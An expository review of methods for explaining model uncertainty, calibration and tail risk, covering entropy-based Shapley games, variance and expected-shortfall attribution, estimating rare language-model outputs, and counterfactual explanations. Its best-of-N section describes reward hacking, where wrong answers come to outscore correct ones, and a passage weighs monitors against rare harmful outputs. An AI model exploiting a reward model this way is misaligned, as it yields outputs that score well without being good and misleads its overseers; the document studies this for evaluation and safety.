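# Explaining Why a Model Is Uncertain or Prone to Rare Outputs

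## What it means to explain a distribution and not a single prediction

Interpretability research studies why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Most methods trace a single output, such as a diagnosis, a price or a sentence, to parts of the input or the model. A smaller body of work explains the distribution that the output comes from, including why a model is uncertain, why it is more confident than its accuracy justifies, or why a very small fraction of its runs produce extreme outputs.

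Suppose one forecast of tomorrow's demand for a product is 100 units, give or take 1, and another is 100 units, give or take 20. A shop can order exactly for the first forecast but needs spare stock for the second. A *point attribution* scores how much each input feature or internal part of the model contributed to one prediction. Here it explains only the number 100, so it can be identical for both forecasts.

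*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, that take random values between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best single prediction is X, so a standard point attribution gives X all the credit and Z none, even though Z alone determines how much the outcome may vary around that prediction. An *uncertainty attribution* scores each feature for its contribution to that spread. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes the example of a medical system that shows a doctor which patterns in the input make a diagnosis uncertain.

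### Spread and its sources

The *predictive distribution* is the full set of outputs a model could give for an input, with their probabilities. For an image classifier it is a list of class probabilities; for a language model it covers every text the model could write in reply. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures its spread when the outputs are numbers. *Entropy* works for outputs of any kind:

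$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A distribution with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely outcomes have 10 bits.

The same spread can have different sources. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give 50–50 odds in both cases, but a dictionary would answer only the question about the word. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge.

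To tell them apart, researchers often use an ensemble: several models for the same task, or several random variants of one model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out the standard split for M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

The average entropy of the members measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the total entropy measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from their disagreement. If two members both assign "yes" a probability of 50%, the total is 1 bit, all aleatoric. If one assigns "yes" a probability of 100% and the other 0%, the total is still 1 bit, but all epistemic. Variance splits similarly into the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Two members that each forecast 100 with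 a standard deviation of 20 have a total variance of 400, all aleatoric. Two members that forecast 80 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a total variance of 401, nearly all epistemic. Both ensembles have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 20, but only the second, whose members disagree, is likely to improve with more data.

Researchers dispute how much the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall under either label depending on the model and the features. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even when a learner has narrowed its options to two models, each certain of the opposite answer. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between models call it maximal in this case, while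 those who count the models still compatible with the data call it close to minimal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such conflicts to having two terms for more than two concepts. Estimates of the two uncertainties are also strongly correlated in practice, with rank correlations from 0.8 to 0.999 in experiments across many methods cited by Kirchhof and colleagues.

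Part of the link between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two. If two members are each certain, they either agree or differ, so their disagreement is either 0 bits or 1 bit. In an ensemble of N members, the two parts depend on each other when the average member entropy is at or below log(2)/N, which is 0.2 bits for five members. Suppose one of two members is certain and the other gives a 1% chance to an alternative. The total entropy is about 0.045 bits, and the formula counts 0.040 of that as aleatoric, even though the members differ about whether the alternative is possible. A low epistemic score is therefore weak evidence that a highly confident model has learned its subject.

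### Calibration

Variance and entropy describe a single prediction, while *calibration* compares a model's confidence with its results over many predictions. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident.

The usual check groups predictions by confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* The model listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, stated a probability for each, and then attempted them. It settled 9 of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open.

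| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band; its probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it had only nine successes. The main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), *expected calibration error*, summarizes such a table as the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each band by its share of the predictions. Here it is 0.513, where 0 is perfect. The probabilities still helped to rank the conjectures. A randomly chosen solved conjecture received a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, against 50% for chance, although that figure is rough because there were so few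 successes. Confidence scores can therefore help to sort cases even when they are inaccurate as probabilities, and that may be enough for a warning system.

Models can also be underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence for each answer. On questions that nobody could answer without direct access to a particular object or event, the stronger models stated 25%, the rate for blind guessing among four options, but were right considerably more often than that. Across all questions, five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between stated probability and result) than a guesser who always states 25%, even though several of those five were reasonably accurate.

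Calibration is also an average over many predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case and has little use for its reliability across all patients. Averaging also hides rare failures, because changing one right answer in a million to a wrong one changes the expected calibration error by at most a millionth.

### Tails

*Tail risk* is the probability or size of extreme outcomes, and neither variance nor entropy measures it. Suppose a model outputs exactly 100 except once in a million runs, when it outputs 1,100. Its standard deviation is 1, the same as for the narrow demand forecast, and its entropy is about 0.00002 bits. It is highly predictable by both measures, even though its worst output is eleven times its usual one. Variance or entropy can also be high without any extreme outcomes. A model that outputs 80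 or 120 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 20 but never exceeds 120. A chatbot that chooses evenly among 1,024 wordings of the same refusal has 10 bits of entropy but no harmful outputs.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Formally, for every t > 0, e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x grows without limit as x grows. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) classifies the normal distribution as light-tailed and the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal, as heavy-tailed. The difference matters when extrapolating from ordinary outcomes to extreme ones. If both distributions have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a normal outcome exceeds 200 about once in 3.5 million draws, and a log-normal outcome about once in 6,000.

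A distribution can have a dangerous tail without being heavy-tailed. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes that any distribution with bounded values is light-tailed. This covers the outputs of the model that gives 100 or 1,100, and any harm score that runs from 0 to 1, however often it reaches 1. For such scores, the useful quantity is the probability of crossing a threshold.

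### Which queries arrive, and what one query yields

Two distributions matter for a language model. The first is the distribution of inputs, where most queries are harmless and a few are hostile or strange. The second is the distribution of outputs for a fixed query, which exists because the model samples its answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat these as two axes of safety evaluation and observe that most tests vary the inputs but sample only one or a few answers to each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This probability is often small but not zero, so a query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer after thousands of samples.

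Different distributions of risk across queries can produce the same overall failure rate. If a behaviour appears in one answer per million, every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, or one query in a million might trigger it every time while the others never do. A developer who repeatedly samples one ordinary query will eventually see the failure if the risk is spread evenly, but never if it comes only from triggers. A filter can block a trigger, but it doesn't help when every query carries the same risk. A user who finds a trigger can also reproduce the behaviour at will.

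Rates this low matter because of scale. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one independently sampled answer, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behaviour, a million queries will produce it once on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A test of 1,000 such queries would have a 0.1% chance of catching it, so a clean result would provide almost no evidence about whether the behaviour will appear in use.

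### Dividing a quantity among its causes

Attribution divides some quantity among contributors, which may be input features or internal parts such as neurons. Much of the work on uncertainty uses the *Shapley value*, an idea from the theory of cooperative games. The analyst first chooses a payoff v(S) for every set S of features, for example the average prediction when only the features in S are known. Features then join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in payoff when it joins. Since the credit depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For feature j among d features:

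$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The scores always add up to the payoff with all features known minus the payoff with none. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so practical methods approximate the sum.

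In the example of Watson and colleagues, suppose X is 0.8 and Z is 0.9. The expected outcome is 0.5 when neither is known. Learning X raises it to 0.8 whether or not Z is known, and learning Z never changes it, so with the expected outcome as the payoff, X scores 0.3 and Z scores 0. With the variance of the outcome as the payoff, Z scores about 0.48, and X scores about −0.08 because knowing X removes a little uncertainty. The formula is the same in both cases, so the choice of payoff determines what the scores explain. Watson and colleagues use entropy as the payoff in their method.

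### What counts as anticipating a rare harmful output

Anticipating a rare output can mean estimating its probability, such as that a model will produce usable weapon instructions about once in ten million queries. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs that number, even if nobody knows which queries are responsible. It can also mean identifying the inputs that trigger the behaviour, which lets a developer filter them or retrain the model without knowing how often they arrive. A third meaning is giving a warning before the behaviour occurs. Jones and colleagues aim to warn developers before deployment, while a monitor might react to a signal inside the model before a harmful answer reaches the user. Monitoring is hard because harmful answers are rare. If one answer in a million is harmful and the monitor flags 1% of harmless answers, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for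 every harmful answer it catches.

Evidence on whether explaining distributions helps with any of these tasks comes from six kinds of work. Mathematical analysis can establish what a score must add up to and when it must be zero, under assumptions that trained networks may not satisfy. Tests on inputs show whether a method finds a source of noise that the researchers planted. Interventions on a model's internal parts can show that a part causes a change in confidence. Correlational studies can't show causation, but a signal that only accompanies errors may still be good enough for a warning. Brute-force sampling, which means running a model a very large number of times and counting, gives a true rate to check estimates against, as long as the event is common enough to count. Forecasts checked against larger query sets come closest to the conditions of deployment, but they hold only while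 later queries resemble the ones in the test.

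## What mathematics shows about attributing variance, entropy and tail risk

Each choice of payoff for the Shapley value defines a *game*, and mathematicians can prove what a game's scores add up to and when a score must be zero. Most of these proofs assume the analyst knows the true distribution of the data. Nobody does in practice, so the proofs describe what a method would measure under ideal conditions.

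### Entropy as the payoff

Watson and colleagues analyse several games built on information theory. Two of them, which come from earlier work, measure how far a prediction based on a few features is from the full prediction, which uses all of them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between p and q is the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q, and it is 0 only if p and q are the same. In the KL game, the payoff for a set S of known features is minus the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction from S. In the cross-entropy game, the payoff is minus the average total number of bits. The two payoffs differ by the same amount for every S, so each feature has the same score in both games.

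The KL divergence responds to any change in the distribution, including a shift in its mean, so a feature can score highly in the KL game without affecting uncertainty. Watson and colleagues therefore introduce games whose payoff is entropy itself:

$$v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S), \qquad v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

In the *conditional-entropy game*, v_H, the payoff is the entropy of the outcome Y given only the features in S. In the *averaged-entropy game*, v_H*, the payoff is the entropy of the prediction from a complete input, averaged over the possible values of the features not in S.

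| Game | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|
| Mean | This prediction minus the average prediction |
| KL or cross-entropy | Divergence between the full prediction and the prediction with no features known |
| Conditional entropy | Entropy of this prediction minus entropy with no features known |
| Averaged entropy | Entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy over all inputs |

A positive score in either entropy game means that the feature's value adds uncertainty. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a feature is 1 in 80% of cases. The outcome is "yes" 75% of the time when the feature is 1 and 50% of the time when it is 0. Someone who doesn't know the feature's value gives "yes" a probability of 70%, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Learning that the feature is 0 raises the entropy to 1 bit.

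The averaged-entropy game can be solved exactly for the earlier example, where X and Z are uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is normal with mean X and standard deviation Z. When x and z are both known, the entropy of Y is 1.42 + ln z, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This doesn't depend on x, so X scores 0. The average of ln Z is −1, so Z scores 1 + ln z, which is 0.89 nats when z is 0.9 and −1.30 nats when z is 0.1. In the mean game, by contrast, only X gets credit.

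X does receive credit in the conditional-entropy game. Suppose z is 0.1. Someone who knows Z but not X can only place Y within a range about one unit wide. Learning X narrows this to about 0.1 on either side of x and lowers the entropy by about 1.06 nats. This game suits a doctor who wants to know which measurement would reduce her uncertainty. If she already has all the measurements and wants to know what makes this case less predictable than most, the averaged-entropy game is more suitable. Watson and colleagues use averaged entropy in all their experiments, mainly because conditional entropy requires a separate prediction for every subset of features, and most trained models accept only complete inputs.

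A score of zero also means different things in different games. Watson and colleagues prove that in the KL, cross-entropy and conditional-entropy games, a feature adds nothing to a set S at any input if and only if the outcome is independent of that feature given S. In the mean game, independence still guarantees a zero, but a feature can also score zero when the outcome depends on it, as Z shows. Their theorem doesn't cover the averaged-entropy game and couldn't, because X scores 0 everywhere in that game although it sets the mean of Y. A zero there is therefore evidence about the spread of predictions, not about the predictions themselves.

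Effects can also cancel at a single input. In an example from Watson and colleagues, learning one feature raises the probability of an outcome from 40% to 60%. Both probabilities give the same entropy, so the feature contributes zero when it is added first. A feature that raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 99% would also leave the entropy unchanged. Exact cancellation is extremely rare among possible distributions, but Watson and colleagues warn that near-cancellation may be common in finite data.

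Their experiments show that the scores can identify sources of spread in small problems. On four standard datasets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes, they added a little random noise to one feature of the test data, and that feature received large positive or negative scores. For feature selection, they built a synthetic problem with ten features, five of which set the variance of the outcome and five its mean. In the variance model, 90% of the scores for one variance feature fell between −0.48 and 1.03, compared with −0.05 and 0.13 for one mean feature. When they deleted half the data, a relevant feature still outranked an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

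With 40 features, each score is a weighted average over more than 500 billion sets of features. Just over 0.1% of those sets account for half of the weight in the Shapley formula, but reaching 90% requires more than half of the sets.

### Variance across all inputs

Entropy games explain the spread of one prediction. Statisticians have a separate set of tools for explaining why a model's outputs vary across a whole population of inputs. These tools start from the law of total variance:

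$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_S)\bigr]$$

For any set S of features, the total variance is the variance that S explains plus the average variance that remains once S is known. The *Sobol indices* apply this to single features. A feature's lower index is the variance it explains alone. Its upper index is the average variance that remains once every other feature is known, so it includes effects that the feature has only in combination with others.

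*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) uses explained variance as the payoff of a Shapley game. If the inputs are independent, a feature's score is the variance it explains alone plus an equal share of the variance from each interaction it is part of. This score always lies between the feature's first-order and total Sobol indices.

The X and Z example shows how this differs from an entropy attribution. The outcome is Y = X + Z × noise, where the noise is standard normal and counts as a third input. The total variance is 5/12, and the shares are as follows.

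| Input | Lower Sobol index | Upper Sobol index | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Noise | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Z alone explains none of the variance, because knowing it doesn't change the expected outcome. It only makes the noise larger or smaller, so it shares credit for their combined effect with the noise and gets 10% of the total. In the averaged-entropy game, Z got all the credit. Both results are correct. Outcomes differ across the population mostly because of noise, while one prediction is less certain than another only because of Z. A developer who wants to know why a particular prompt produces erratic answers is asking about a single prediction, so a population-level variance share could lead her to dismiss the feature responsible.

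### Predictions with several outputs

The hourly values in a weather forecast depend on one another, as do the words in a language model's reply. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaged-entropy game to predictions with multiple dependent outputs at three levels, each of which scores every feature's effect on entropy. The marginal level uses the entropy of each output separately, the sequential level uses the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the joint level uses the entropy of all the outputs together.

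Koenen and colleagues prove that a feature's sequential scores always add up to its joint score. The difference between the joint score and the sum of the marginal scores measures how the feature changes the dependence between outputs. They built a synthetic forecast of four outputs in which one feature controls only the correlation between them. That feature scored exactly zero at the marginal level but had the largest negative scores at the sequential level, so explaining each output separately would have missed it.

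Their result also shows that joint entropy can fall while tail risk rises. Suppose a forecast treats demand on two days as jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature raises the correlation between the days from 0 to 0.92. The joint entropy falls by 0.94 nats because demand on one day now helps predict demand on the other. But the days now tend to be high together, so the standard deviation of total demand rises from 1.41 to 1.96, and the chance that the total exceeds its mean by more than 5 rises from about 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 190. An attribution of joint entropy would count the feature as reducing uncertainty, even though it makes a total that high about 26 times as likely.

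Entropies are hard to estimate for models that provide only samples. Koenen and colleagues compared two forecasters of electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos, at 100 starting points. Their average errors were almost the same (0.127 and 0.13), but dependence between outputs accounted for a much larger share of the attribution for Chronos than for DeepAR. Two estimation methods agreed closely on DeepAR, whose forecasts are close to normally distributed, but differed substantially on Chronos. All of these tests used numerical forecasts, and the estimates may not be any easier for text, where the space of possible outputs is far larger.

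### Dividing the tail

Finance has the most developed theory of tail attribution, because banks must hold capital against rare losses and want to know which positions require it. The simplest measure is a quantile, known in finance as value-at-risk: the level that losses exceed in, say, the worst 5% of cases. It ignores how bad those cases are. *Expected shortfall* is the average outcome in them:

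$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid Y \ge q\,]$$

Here high values of Y are bad, and q is the quantile. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) notes that expected shortfall has replaced the quantile as the official measure for banks' minimum capital. In *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021) describe the usual way to estimate both from 500 days of trading. The 25th-largest loss is the 95% quantile, or value-at-risk, and the average of the 25 largest losses is the expected shortfall.

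If the total is a sum of parts, the standard way to divide its expected shortfall among them is *Euler allocation*. Each part's score is its average contribution in the cases where the total is extreme, E[Yᵢ | Y ≥ q], and these scores add up to the expected shortfall. The name comes from Leonhard Euler's theorem that if a quantity doubles when all its parts double, it equals the sum of each part's size times the rate at which the quantity grows with that part.

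Consider a total with two independent parts. A is standard normal, and B is 20 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. A causes nearly all of the everyday variation because B is almost always 0.

| Quantity divided | Total | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.40 | 1.00 (71%) | 0.40 (29%) |
| Worst 5%, Euler | 2.43 | 2.03 (84%) | 0.40 (16%) |
| Worst 1%, Euler | 4.43 | 2.43 (55%) | 2.00 (45%) |
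| Worst 0.1%, Euler | 20.0 | 0.0 (0%) | 20.0 (100%) |
| Worst 0.1%, Shapley | 20.0 | 1.7 (8%) | 18.3 (92%) |

Each variance score here is the part's covariance with the total, which Hagan and colleagues show is the Shapley value for the variance of any sum. These scores rank A well above B, but B accounts for essentially all of the worst 0.1%, because A has less than a one in 10²² chance of exceeding 10, as it would need to do to reach that region alone. A tail attribution shows B's role only if the cutoff is extreme enough. At the 5% level, B's share of the tail is smaller than its share of the variance.

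An entropy attribution would do even worse. Switching B on adds only 0.008 nats to the entropy of the total, while doubling the standard deviation of A would add 0.69 nats, almost 90 times as much. Entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are, not how large they are, so B's score would be the same if its rare value were 20,000.

The two bottom rows of the table differ because Euler allocation uses only the actual total, while the Shapley value also uses A without B. In the cases where the total is extreme, A is about 0 on average, so Euler allocation assigns it about 0. The worst 0.1% of A alone averages 3.4, and the Shapley value counts half of that toward A's share. Both divisions are exact, and neither is more correct in general.

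No formula can make up for a sample that lacks the rare event. In 500 independent draws, there is a 61% chance that B is 0 every time, and every method in the table would then give B a score of zero. A tail attribution can divide only the extremes that somebody has observed, simulated or calculated.

Engineers have worked on this problem for physical systems. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) defines "target Shapley effects", which divide credit for the occurrence of a failure, such as an output above a safety threshold, among the inputs. For the event that A + B exceeds 10, B would receive practically all the credit. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) estimates such scores with *importance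 sampling*, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then reweights the results to recover the true probabilities. An engineer who has estimated the failure probability this way can compute the scores from the same samples, without running the model again.

For models more complicated than a sum, *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) sets out axioms for *risk attribution*. The scores must add up to the total risk, a feature that the model ignores must score zero, and two features with interchangeable roles and distributions must score the same. Shapley values satisfy all three if the payoff for a set of features is the risk when only those features vary and the others stay at fixed baseline values. Unlike point attributions, the risk scores for the sum of two models can't in general equal the scores for each model added together, because risks partly cancel when they combine.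 For example, if two independent losses each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 1.41.

Chen's axioms also show why explaining one extreme outcome is a poor substitute for explaining the tail. Suppose a portfolio holds two assets whose returns have interchangeable distributions, and on its worst day the first lost 9 and the second lost 1. A point attribution for that day assigns 90% of the loss to the first asset, but both carry the same risk, and on the next bad day the losses could be reversed. Anyone who studies a single harmful model output to prevent others faces the same problem, because an explanation can be accurate about that output and still misidentify what makes such outputs likely.

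A risk attribution can also show how much of the tail is unexplained. Chen trained a neural network to predict Google's daily share returns from 12 industry factors, then divided the average loss on the worst 5% of days in 2023 among those factors and the network's own error. The error, which represented events specific to the company, contributed the most, so a warning system that tracked only the industry factors would have missed the largest source of risk.

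### Picking the best of many samples

The tail matters even more when a system searches for extreme values. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to the same question, and a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) selects the highest-scoring one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies what happens as N grows when the reward model is imperfect.

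The method succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer outscores the best-scoring wrong one. With two answers, this depends on which kind usually scores higher, but with thousands it depends on the shapes of the two distributions' upper tails, where both top scores lie. Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many draws, to derive three regimes. As the number of answers grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the correct answers have the dominant tail and 0% if the wrong answers do. In a rare balanced case, it approaches a value in between.

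If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of N is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). The mean counts once, while the standard deviation counts more and more as N grows. So if correct answers (c) have the higher mean but wrong answers (w) have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first improves and later falls. The wrong answers catch up at about

$$N^* = e^{r^2/2}$$

where r is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two standard deviations. This number is very sensitive to the spread. If the means differ by 1, wrong answers catch up after about 268,000 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.2, after about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and after about 7 when they differ by 0.5. Yano and colleagues call the resulting decline reward hacking, the general name for outputs that score well without being good. The opposite case also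 exists: if correct answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, accuracy falls at first and then recovers.

Even when an imperfect reward model would eventually select correct answers, its failure rate falls slowly as the number of sampled answers, N, grows. A perfect selector fails only when none of the answers is correct. If each answer is right 10% of the time, the chance of that with 100 answers is about 1 in 38,000, and it shrinks exponentially as N grows. With an imperfect selector and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only as a power of N.

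Yano and colleagues tested the theory with six reward models on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance, and this combination eventually makes accuracy decline as more answers are sampled. They also built a rule that estimates N* from the scores alone and stops sampling early. The rule improved accuracy and saved computation where more samples hurt, but gave no improvement where accuracy kept rising. It assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score is correct, and the tests covered only problems with checkable answers.

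This is the clearest theoretical argument for explaining distributions in order to anticipate failures. An accurate explanation of why the reward model prefers correct answers on average would still lead to the wrong prediction for large N. The result also qualifies a common worry about heavy tails, because a heavy-tailed score distribution is harmless here if its extremes are correct answers. Which outputs are in the tail matters as well as how heavy it is.

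### Exact scores and actual causes

Scores that add up exactly to the total risk may still not show what would reduce it. In *RiskTrace*, Sui and Tang (2026) give an example in which a bank's capital charge equals the larger of two trades, each of size 1. The Shapley value assigns half the charge to each trade, but removing either one leaves the charge at 1 because the other remains. Similarly, if either of two features were enough to trigger a harmful output, each would score half, but a safety team that filtered out only one would not reduce the risk.

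Sui and Tang distinguish several questions about the same risk figure, including how it responds to a small change, what happens if one part is removed, and how to divide it in the accounts. Answering one may not answer the others. They also checked eleven sets of rules for capital, margin and related charges. In seven, Euler scores don't always add up to the full charge, typically because of fixed amounts, caps or sudden switches in the formula. Shapley scores add up in all eleven, although in three only when the formula gives a valid charge for every subset of a portfolio's trades. The proof that Shapley scores add up needs no assumption about how the risk arises, which is why they add up so reliably and also why adding up is weak evidence about causes.

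The scores also depend on how the analyst fills in missing features. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the general point that feature importance depends on the population, the rule for missing features and the quantity the analyst divides, as well as on the model. Owen and Prieur give the example of a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, where the two inputs are normal with correlation ρ. The ignored input receives a share of ρ²/2, or 32% when the correlation is 0.8, if the analyst fills in a missing input with values that are plausible given the known one, but it receives nothing if the analyst draws missing values independently.

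Independent draws, though, combine values that rarely or never occur together, and a model's behaviour on such inputs may be meaningless. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user. The 32% is useful for a monitor, since the ignored input helps predict the output, but it is misleading for a developer who wants to change the output, because editing that input has no effect.

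## Tests of methods that trace uncertainty to inputs

A score can satisfy every axiom and still point to the wrong feature, because practical methods rely on trained networks and approximations. Researchers therefore test uncertainty attributions on problems where they know what makes the model uncertain. For example, they let one feature control the noise or leave one kind of image out of the training data, then check whether the scores identify that source of uncertainty. When they don't know the source, they remove the highest-scoring features and check whether the uncertainty falls.

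### Small changes to the input

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how fast uncertainty changes as one feature changes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies it to networks that have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. Sampling the weights repeatedly produces an ensemble of networks. The networks also take an extra random input, which represents influences that the features don't record.

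For each test case, they draw 200 sets of weights and run each set with 200 values of the extra input. Differences between the sets' average outputs measure epistemic uncertainty, and the spread within each set measures aleatoric uncertainty. If σ is either of these quantities, the score of feature i is its average absolute slope over N test cases:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

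One test of the method used 500 artificial data points that follow y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3|cos(x₂/2)|ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The input x₁ sets the average outcome, and x₂ sets only how noisy it is. The scores correctly attributed aleatoric uncertainty to x₂. They attributed epistemic uncertainty to x₁, which makes sense because few data points had high values of x₁.

A slope describes how uncertainty changes, though, and does little to explain why it is high. In this problem the noise is strongest at x₂ = 0, where the slope is 0, and it disappears near x₂ = 3.14, where the slope is steepest. A slope-based explanation of the noise at x₂ = 0 would therefore give the feature responsible a score of 0. Averaging over many cases hides this problem.

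One of the real datasets shows that a point attribution can miss features that strongly affect uncertainty. The task was to predict the wear of a ship's gas turbine, and the temperature and pressure of the incoming air were each constant across all the examples. These two features barely affected the network's predictions, but its epistemic uncertainty rose steeply when either one changed. A point attribution would score both near zero, even though a change in the weather would give the network inputs unlike any in its training data.

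### Searching for a similar input without the uncertainty

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), a method that looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. CLUE needs a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. Because the autoencoder has learned from real data, its reconstructions tend to look realistic.

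The search starts from the code of the uncertain input. At each step, the autoencoder turns the current code z into an input x̂, the model's uncertainty about x̂ is calculated from its output, and the algorithm adjusts z to reduce

$$L(z) = H(y \mid \hat x) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat x - x_0 \rVert_1$$

The first term is the uncertainty, and the second is the total change from the original input x₀, weighted by λ. The search stops after at most 35 steps, and the explanation is the difference between the result and the original. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the result might be the same digit with its lower part corrected. Different starting codes can lead to different explanations, since any of several changes may make the model certain.

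Following the slope without an autoencoder can also lower a network's uncertainty, but the changes often look like random specks. To test whether CLUE finds real causes, Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on real data and treated it as the true source. They drew artificial data from it, trained a Bayesian network on those data and generated explanations for the cases that the network was uncertain about. They then used the generative model to find the true uncertainty of each changed input.

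The tests compared CLUE with a single step along the slope and with a method that replaces selected features with their expected values. Each method received a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) that combined the amount of uncertainty removed with the size of the change. CLUE did best on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

| Method | Digits, epistemic | Digits, aleatoric | Law school, epistemic | Law school, aleatoric |
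|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Replacing features | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| One step along the slope | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Replacing features worked better on the law-school data, which have only four features. CLUE also depends on a good autoencoder. With a weak one, it highlights details that the autoencoder can't reproduce, whether or not they made the model uncertain.

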